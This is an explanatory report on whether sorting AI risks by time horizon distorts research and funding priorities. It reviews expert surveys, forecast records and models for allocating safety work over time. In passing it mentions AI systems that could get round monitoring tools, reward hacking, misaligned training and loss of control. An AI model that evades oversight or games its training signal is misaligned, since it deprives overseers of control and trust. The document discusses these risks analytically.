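# Whether sorting AI risks by time horizon misleads research priorities and funding

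## What it means to sort AI risks by time horizon

Researchers, funders and governments often sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups by time horizon, or how far ahead they expect a harm to occur. Near-term risks are harms that AI systems already cause or will probably cause soon, such as biased decisions, fraud and loss of privacy. Long-term risks are harms that people expect later, from much more capable systems. The standard example is a system that its makers can no longer control.

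An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little human supervision, may make up a fact or write faulty code and act on the error before anyone can step in. A far more capable system might one day run outside anyone's control, with no clear way to get control back. Sorting by time horizon separates these risks, labeling the first near-term and the second long-term. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, meaning those that come from the spread of AI across society. It places both risks under malfunctions, even though it judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control.

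Sorting risks by time horizon can change what a funder's money achieves. Suppose a foundation runs one programme for present harms and one for future catastrophes, each with enough money for a single grant. A team proposes tools for monitoring and stopping AI agents, which would prevent 6 units of harm now and 6 later. Each programme also has a rival proposal that would prevent 8 units of the harm it covers and none of the other kind. Each programme's officer counts only the harm within their remit and picks the rival, so the foundation prevents 16 units. Funding the tools and either rival would have prevented 20. But if later AI systems were clever enough to get round the tools, the tools would prevent only 6 units in total, and funding the two rivals would be the better choice.

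Oversight is how people check and correct what an AI system or its developer does. In that example, poor oversight would be a shared cause, a weakness that contributes to both early and late harms. Work on a shared cause is cross-cutting, while the rival proposals are horizon-specific, because each reduces only early harms or only late ones. Whether the foundation loses by splitting its programmes depends largely on the monitoring tools' transfer rate, which is their effectiveness against late harms as a fraction of their effectiveness against early ones. The foundation loses by splitting if the rate is close to one, and loses nothing if it is zero.

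### Two camps, and a quarrel that seemed to be about dates

The labels describe people as well as risks. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI later on. Baum traced the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. The presentists emerged when the early predictions failed and most of the field turned to narrow systems that worked.

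Presentists and futurists differ in more than the time horizon they study. Baum writes that some futurists simply want to build a general intelligence, while others start from the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future lives, which could far outnumber present ones. They conclude that even a small chance of a future AI ending civilization or changing its course deserves attention, whether that AI is decades or centuries away. Presentist researchers reply that nobody can test claims about systems that do not exist, which puts the subject outside normal science. Presentists who work on social harms point to the people AI hurts today, and some of them call the futurists' worries a distraction. Baum finds it ironic that some futurists pass over racial bias in criminal sentencing because of the same principle of equality that makes it an outrage.

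Baum conceded that the two camps are a generalisation and that some experts support both claims. The division has since become dated. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides.

An exchange from 2016 illustrates how badly the camps could misread each other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that AI far beyond human ability could be an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, responded with a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked 193 fellows of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, when we will achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10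 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom's book expressly does not assume that a breakthrough is close, and Bostrom thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. When Bostrom had asked the most-cited AI researchers about outcomes, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic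 risks of climate change. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted a personal insult to Bostrom but maintained that claims about AI risk need data.

The two sides, though, did not differ much on the question the data answered. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) interpret the dispute as one about importance (how much the risk from superhuman AI matters) and tractability (whether anyone can make progress on it now). Other remarks from the period fit that interpretation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, saying we cannot do so productively because "we've never set foot on the planet". Although the comparison suggests distance, Ng's stated reason was that the work would be useless today.

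Later arguments for giving AI risk a low priority show a similar mix of reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning and counts the speakers behind each. Two speakers argue that a distant timeline makes the risk less urgent, while five argue that other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, outweigh it. Two more chains rest on the claim that any probability of doom is speculation. The numbers are far too small to show how common each view is, but the arguments show that a person can give AI catastrophe a low priority without holding any view about its date.

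### Four dimensions under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone looked at how various writers had defined "near-term" and "long-term" and found four separate distinctions running together:

- **Capabilities:** whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to focus on effects that are fairly certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
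- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects of every scale or to put the very large ones first.

Writers switch between these four criteria without saying so, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those that society faces today, but long-term issues by capabilities, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons a researcher might choose one problem over another. All four are matters of degree, and they are not fully independent, because someone who wants to work on the largest possible harms will usually have to accept speculation.

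Four risks, placed on all four dimensions, come out roughly as follows.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acts on its own error | Present systems | Immediate | Well documented | Usually small, larger in critical uses |
| Loss of control | Much more advanced systems | Possibly permanent | Speculative | Up to human extinction |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Present systems or slightly better | Immediate, perhaps lasting | Uncertain | Possibly very large |
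| Lasting inequality from biased systems | Present systems | Decades or longer | Bias documented, persistence speculative | Large, across many people |

An agent's errors and a loss of control fit the customary labels in every column, but help with building a biological weapon does not. That risk is uncertain and extreme, as long-term risks are supposed to be, yet Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that those models would help novices build such weapons.

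Lasting inequality also breaks the pairing, because the systems that contribute to it exist now but the worst effects may lie far ahead. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have irreversible consequences for inequality. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how biased algorithms, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality than exists today. A funder of near-term work might pay to correct the bias without considering what happens in 40 years, while a funder of long-term work might never examine the system.

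The strength of this case depends on what "lasting" means. Some people who care most about the far future think in centuries or millions of years, and neither source shows how a biased scoring system from the 2020s would still matter then. Prunkl and Whittlestone put the point as a question, which seems about right for the evidence. That question is already a serious one for a funder who thinks in decades.

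Dividing risks into near-term and long-term also leaves little room for the medium term. Prunkl and Whittlestone want more attention to how current trends will affect particular sectors over 5 to 10 years, while the range suggested on the University of Cambridge page is 5 to 15 years. The argument on that page is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious, so there may be a period in between when people can both foresee the effects and act on them.

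### Safety and ethics are a different division

Many people assume that the AI safety research community works on later harms and the AI ethics community on earlier ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts this usage for convenience, calling the group concerned with immediate impacts "AI-Ethics" and the group concerned with existential threats "AI-Safety". The labels are a rough guide to who argues with whom, but a poor guide to when the harms would occur.

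AI safety and AI ethics don't divide cleanly into long-term and near-term risks, partly because of how safety is defined. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. Its list of concerns includes both existential threats and ordinary problems, such as how a system copes with conditions that differ from its training. The research literature shows a similar mix. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of safety and ethics papers and finds words about catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. But technical bugs and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, also appear only there, and those are problems for systems already in use. The ethics papers are the ones that cover climate and environmental inequity, whose effects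 can last for generations.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) offers a better account of the difference, in which safety researchers frame AI alignment as a problem of control and ethicists frame it as a problem of justice. The two groups still work on some of the same problems. Ethicists who ask for transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability are both dealing with models whose workings nobody can see into. So a figure for "AI safety" in funding records does not measure spending on long-term risks.

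A taxonomy without dates can still leave out one community's concerns. Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how harm comes about, yet their 2026 edition omits bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. They narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other bodies.

### Assessing each risk by ordinary risk analysis

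Another option is to assess each risk with the methods that companies and insurers already use, instead of arguing about which time category it belongs in. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, regardless of when the harm might occur. An analyst estimates how likely each harm is, how much damage it would do and how much room there is for better control, then places it on a grid of likelihood against impact. The organisation can tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else (as with insurance) or end the activity that causes it. A chemical company does this when it guards against spills this year while also planning for a future in which it can no longer sell its main product.

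On such a grid, biased decisions in public services would have a very high likelihood and a moderate impact. Human extinction through AI would have the highest impact, but experts disagree enormously about its likelihood. This disagreement is the method's main practical problem, because two careful analysts could put the same risk in opposite corners. Some critics of the talk about extinction also object on political grounds. They think the choice of which risks to put on the grid already favours certain interests, and they would decline to take part. The method at least lets people separate an argument about how big a risk is from an argument about who gains when others discuss it.

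However, a grid with one entry per risk does not solve the foundation's problem. The foundation could still assign an agent's errors to one department and loss of control to another, just as it could with two date labels. Someone still has to ask whether the risks share a cause.

### Three claims to test

The charge that sorting by time horizon misleads is really three claims, and they can come apart.

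Time-horizon labels may often be wrong about when a harm will arrive. A harm labelled long-term may arrive within a few years, or one labelled imminent may not come. A single surprise would be weak evidence for or against this concern. A good forecasting record would weaken it, as would evidence that the errors are too small to change a plan.

People who sort AI risks by date may overlook causes that early and late harms share. Some possible shared causes lie in training. Training can leave a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can also encourage reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training signal or test without doing the intended task. Another possible shared cause is a common misuse pathway, the general route a person takes from having access to a model to causing harm with it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near-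 and long-term concerns about AI*, think it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, and Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap*, write of an "alleged" gulf between the communities. The claim that sorting by date leads people to overlook shared causes would fail if early and late harms had different causes, or if measures against the early ones did almost nothing against the late ones. It would also fail if researchers found and worked on the shared causes anyway, whatever their programmes were called.

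Finally, sorting by date may move money and effort to worse uses. This claim matters most to funders and is the hardest to show, because a foundation can misdate a risk, miss its causes and still happen to pay for good work. The evidence has to come from grants, staff numbers and tests, including what companies do under their published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Testing the claim also requires some idea of what the same people would have done without the labels. If budgets follow law, profit or a founder's wishes and would look the same under any taxonomy, the labels are harmless. The claim is also weaker if funders who sort by date support cross-cutting work as readily as those who do not. Horizon-specific work might even prevent more harm for the money, in which case separate programmes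 for early and late harms would be better.

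## How arrival dates are estimated and how often they have been wrong

Whether a risk counts as near-term or long-term depends on an estimate of when it will arrive. For the risks of advanced AI, people usually estimate when machines will be able to do something, such as replace human researchers, and assume the harm will follow. These estimates come from expert surveys, forecasting panels, trend extrapolation and scenarios.

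### Where the dates come from

In an expert survey, researchers give their own dates or probabilities, usually just once. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Half named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline date. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and the team warns that being an expert in AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting.

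Forecasting panels survey the same people repeatedly, which shows how their forecasts change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

Trend extrapolation starts from something measurable. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds those programmers up. Suppose, for illustration, that they work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 0.5. If the gain doubles every six months, it reaches 8 in two years, making the programmers nine times as fast. If it doubles every nine months, that takes three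 years. Forecasters also have to decide what speed would show that AI could do the job alone. The group's older method, based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, had the same weakness because nobody knew what length would be enough.

The arrival date a model produces may not be anyone's considered opinion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model from the research group Epoch that gives 2036 as the median year for transformative AI. The model's inputs extend historical trends, and its result does not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff.

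Scenario writers ask what could happen and in what order. CFG, a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI as a basis for several different futures. The dates in a scenario keep the story coherent, but readers can easily mistake them for predictions. Some scenarios have still held up well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote one about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The blog's author worked on Kokotajlo's next scenario, so this assessment is not independent, and scenarios that held up are more likely to be remembered and written about.

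### How the wording moves the date

The 2023 survey asked in two ways when machines would outdo humans at every task. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a bigger difference. The combined forecast for when machines could outperform people at lower cost was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned jobs, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be capable. A gap had also appeared in an earlier survey. *When Will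 AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, gives an average forecast of 122 years for all jobs. A funder might plan for mass unemployment now or leave it to later generations, depending on which date they read.

Estimates of rare catastrophes are even more sensitive to how the question is put. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower among those who had first seen example odds for other unlikely events.

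Surveys of expert panels can also be flawed. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected to a question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Critics also found an error in how the institute handled a question about what the panel would later conclude, and the institute's staff revised the report.

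### Human-level AI from 2014 to 2026

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the survey dates in circulation came from his work with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median was 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were in that group. People working specifically on general intelligence were the keenest to reply, and they might be expected to favour early dates.

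| Asked in | Respondents | Milestone | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people working in AI | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040 (2050 among the most cited) |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Same | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Same | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Nearly all desk work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
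| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI researchers better than the best humans | Likely in 2027 |

The later surveys used a much stricter definition of arrival, so the jump in estimates from 2040 to 2061 does not show that experts lost confidence. A 2019 survey, covered in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used another definition, under which AI must do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

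The rows that repeat a question are more informative. The estimated date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for all occupations fell from 2164 to 2116 over the same period. A funder who had relied on the steadiness of the first six years would have had no warning of the thirteen-year change.

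### Two estimates from 2026, 23 years apart

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely changed in August. Then METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

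Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These dates depend heavily on METR's rough estimate of the overall acceleration, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

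In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The arrival date is the year in which more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

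Part of the gap comes from these definitions. A company could have superhuman AI researchers internally years before anyone sells a system that can also do the work of lawyers and accountants at an acceptable price. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is more skilled than the institute's definition of AGI requires, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, which implies only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel also answered six months earlier, before the METR estimate, and these figures don't show how much its members would have changed their forecasts.

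A foundation that separates near-term from long-term risks at ten years could put the same risk in either category, depending on which forecast it used. It would classify the risk that people lose control of AI systems that have taken over AI research as near-term if it used the AI Futures Project's forecast, and as long-term if it used the panel's median, although the risk and its causes are the same in both cases. Even under the panel's forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that this risk becomes possible within about 13 years.

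The date an AI capability arrives can differ from the date it causes harm. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between when a capability exists, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions no longer matter. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and regards a loss of control that year as realistic but unlikely. Forecasters have started to ask about harms directly. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about cybercrime losses and catastrophes killing more than 10% of the world's population for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

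### Milestones that came early

The most dramatic early arrivals have been in mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected that it would take 27 years for AI to be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

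A forecast of 60% by 2040 is consistent with arrival in 2026, so the panel was not exactly wrong. Forecasts are easier to fault when they gave a low probability to something that then happened. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025.

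Forecasts sometimes start to look outdated before the survey closes. In spring 2026 the institute's experts predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR had tested a model that managed 3.1 hours.

These cases are memorable because they are extreme. Grace and colleagues could compare the 2022 and 2023 estimates for 32 milestones. The estimated date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

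### Harms and reactions that people expected too soon

Harms that arrived later or smaller than predicted are harder to document, because people who warn of a harm seldom say how much of it to expect by what date. The clearest scored overestimate is of how much AI would matter to the public in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who had registered predictions for that year made this mistake, though they were about right on AI test scores and too low on revenue. Anyone who had counted on public pressure to bring in new rules would have expected them too early.

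The date by which researchers see a 10% chance of full automation has also moved slightly later. Researchers in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every job within 20 years, or by 2036. Researchers in 2023 gave the same chance by 2037, even though the date for a 50% chance had moved earlier.

People also cite driver job losses and election deepfakes (realistic AI-made video or audio) as harms that failed to arrive on time. Both are hard to score. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2027 as the median year for machines that could drive a truck, which is still ahead. They were also estimating what a machine could do, but drivers lose work only when firms buy the trucks and regulators allow them on the road. If adoption is slower than expected, the "imminent" label could be wrong even though the capability forecast was right.

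As for deepfakes, business leaders and other experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation in January 2024 as the top risk for the following two years. They did so again in the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025*, after a year of elections around the world. But they were rating how severe the problem might be, not predicting that deepfakes would change a result, so no election could have proved them wrong.

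Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a forecaster's long-term dates are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the questions for 2025 as people who expected it later.

### The World Economic Forum's two horizons

The World Economic Forum's annual survey sorts risks by time horizon more openly than almost any other source. For the *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents scored 33 risks from 1 to 7 for likely severity over two years and again over ten, and the forum ranked the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked as follows in the last three editions:

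| Edition | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 6 |
| 2025 | 31 | 6 |
| 2026 | 30 | 5 |

In the 2026 edition, AI climbed further between the two horizons than any other risk. The same respondents also ranked it eighth among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 itself, so the climb doesn't show that they saw AI only as a long-term problem. Read together, the rankings imply that AI is pressing this year, negligible next year and pressing again in 2036, which is implausible. The inconsistency comes mostly from how the questions were asked. For the current year, each person picked a single risk, and 4%, or about 50 people, picked AI. A committed minority can lift a risk up that list while barely affecting an average score.

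The categories also overlap. The World Economic Forum defines the AI risk as any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for people, businesses, ecosystems or economies. Misinformation, ranked second over two years, and cyber insecurity, ranked sixth, are listed separately, though AI contributes to both. The forum suggests that respondents may see AI risks as distant or as part of more current ones, so the rank of 30 does not by itself show that they consider AI risks distant.

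The World Economic Forum says that it does not offer predictions, and its past risk rankings have not been reliable ones. Armed conflict, the top current risk in the 2025 edition, had been "overlooked as a leading two-year risk" two years before. When the forum reviewed twenty editions, it found that its long-term rankings of technological risks were among the most volatile, partly because the list of risks kept changing. The 2006 list included nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. The survey can show which dangers influential people are thinking about, and that may affect budgets whether or not those people are right.

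### A range and a review date

A horizon label based on a single median omits most of what forecasters know. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so picking the right expert would not remove it. A more accurate label for loss of control, written at the end of 2026, would give a range for when the necessary capabilities could arrive, from 2027 to after 2065, and name the forecasts behind each end.

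The AI Futures Project's August forecast lasted less than three months, which is less time than many grant applications take. Reviewing a forecast on a fixed calendar date may therefore be too slow, and a funder could add a trigger for review, such as the next METR estimate of how far AI is speeding up research. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

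Estimated arrival dates can be useful even when they are wrong, because they can be ten years out and still put two risks in the right order. Some choices also require an assumption about dates. A research programme that needs eight years to produce anything would do little to protect against a system that arrives in two, so its funders are relying on a later arrival, even if they don't state a date.

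## When the expected date of a risk should change what is worked on

Forecasts of when AI risks will arrive are often wrong, but people working on them still have to decide what to do this year and what to leave for later. The best reason to consider dates is that the same work can be worth far more in one year than in another. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much more. Nearly all of them considered only existential catastrophe from advanced AI and asked how work on it should change with its expected date.

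### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave reasons both for working on a risk early and for waiting. His reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from something else, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Someone who starts later can avoid those mistakes.

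Other kinds of work also gain from an early start. Choosing a direction, which Ord called course setting, is more useful the sooner it happens, because people then spend less time going the wrong way. Self-improvement, such as training or gaining political influence, lasts, so early gains can be used for longer. Growth compounds, and Ord thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through many stages in order. Ord called this serial depth and was least sure of it, since the examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

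Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a particular risk done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He therefore advised spending the next decade setting a course, building skills and recruiting people, and leaving most research on particular risks to later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect.

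The figure of a tenth is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and it depends on how far off the danger is. Ord relied on the survey by Müller and Bostrom, which suggested that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Nearsightedness does seem to have been a problem over about that length of time. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, Ord noted that large language models had not existed nine years earlier, so nobody in 2014 could have experimented on the systems that matter now. But that is also a reason to do specific research once the systems exist, and the disadvantage of starting early shrinks as the danger gets closer.

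### Why an unlikely early arrival can deserve more work

In his essay, Ord mostly assumed a single, distant date. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what to do when the date is very uncertain. If AI arrives early, only people already working on its dangers can help, whereas a late arrival would give many people years to work on them. Less work would be done in total before an early arrival, so each person's work would be a larger share of it and each extra hour might do more good.

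To put numbers on this, Cotton-Barratt needed to know how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. An earlier essay by Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. It assumes that people solve such a problem once their total work reaches a threshold between a lowest plausible amount, x, and a highest, y. The threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort in that range. The chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of work adds about 1 / (z × ln(y/x)) to that chance, so its value is inversely proportional to the total work already done.

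Suppose the threshold lies between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the total goes from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 of a percentage point when the total is 100, and a tenth of that when the total is 1,000.

The 2015 model applies this to two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI first arrives within 20 years. L is the same problem if it arrives in 20 to 70 years. For either problem, written X:

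- v(X) is the expected value of one extra unit of work, from its chance of averting an existential catastrophe.
- p(X) is the probability that people will face the problem.
- m(X) is the probability that the extra unit solves it.
- n(X) is how relevant a unit of work done now is to the problem, allowing for nearsightedness.
- r(X) is the total relevant work that people will put into the problem before they need the answer.

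The value of an extra unit is v(X) = p(X) × m(X), and the logarithmic assumption makes m(X) proportional to n(X) / r(X). Dividing the value for early arrival by the value for late arrival gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less when more work will be done. A fuller version in the appendix includes a term for the range of possible difficulty. Cotton-Barratt left it out of the simple version because it seldom changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

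Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs. The last row of the table belongs to a different model, in which h(X) stands for the work people have already done on a problem.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early arrival against late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work to early arrival against late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
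| r(L)/r(S) | Total work before the deadline, late against early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far, late against early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, an extra unit of work on the early-arrival case is about three times as valuable as one on the late-arrival case, even though the researchers typically thought early arrival only about a fifth as likely.

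### If work now attracts more work later

That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do in future. Cotton-Barratt doubted this and built a growth model that goes to the opposite extreme. In it, the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and a 1% boost today leaves the total 1% higher ever after. Since success depends on the logarithm of the total, that boost adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever people need the answer. What matters is how large a percentage boost one unit gives, which depends on how much work there has already been:

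v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. He tentatively concluded that the field might be neglecting early arrival, and that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other.

The estimates vary too widely to support much more than that. The direct-value result is 0.12 using the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 using the highest. The growth model's result ranges from 0.17 to 17. Perhaps no single respondent gave all the extreme estimates, so the real disagreement may have been narrower. Even so, Cotton-Barratt accepted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

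The probabilities have changed a lot since 2015. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, defined as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. On that forecast, arrival within 20 years is more likely than arrival in 20 to 70 years, so p(S)/p(L) is above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 2. If nothing else changes, the direct-value model gives 2 × 1.5 × 10 = 30 and the growth model gives 2 × 3 = 6, so both now favour early arrival.

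But the other inputs would change too. The AI safety field is much larger than it was, so more work would be done before an early arrival, and r(L)/r(S) may be lower. Researchers can now experiment on systems that are probably similar to those that would exist in an early arrival, which should raise n(S)/n(L). Their experiments also add to the past work on early arrival, so h(L)/h(S) may have dropped below 1. With invented but reasonable values of 3, 2 and 0.5 for these ratios, the direct-value model gives 12 and the growth model gives 1.

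The ratio p(S)/p(L) also depends on the cut-off between early and late, and Cotton-Barratt called the choice of 20 years somewhat arbitrary. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, which leaves about 70% for the period from 5 to 100 years. On this forecast, the ratio is about 0.29 with a five-year cut-off but above 1 with a 20-year cut-off.

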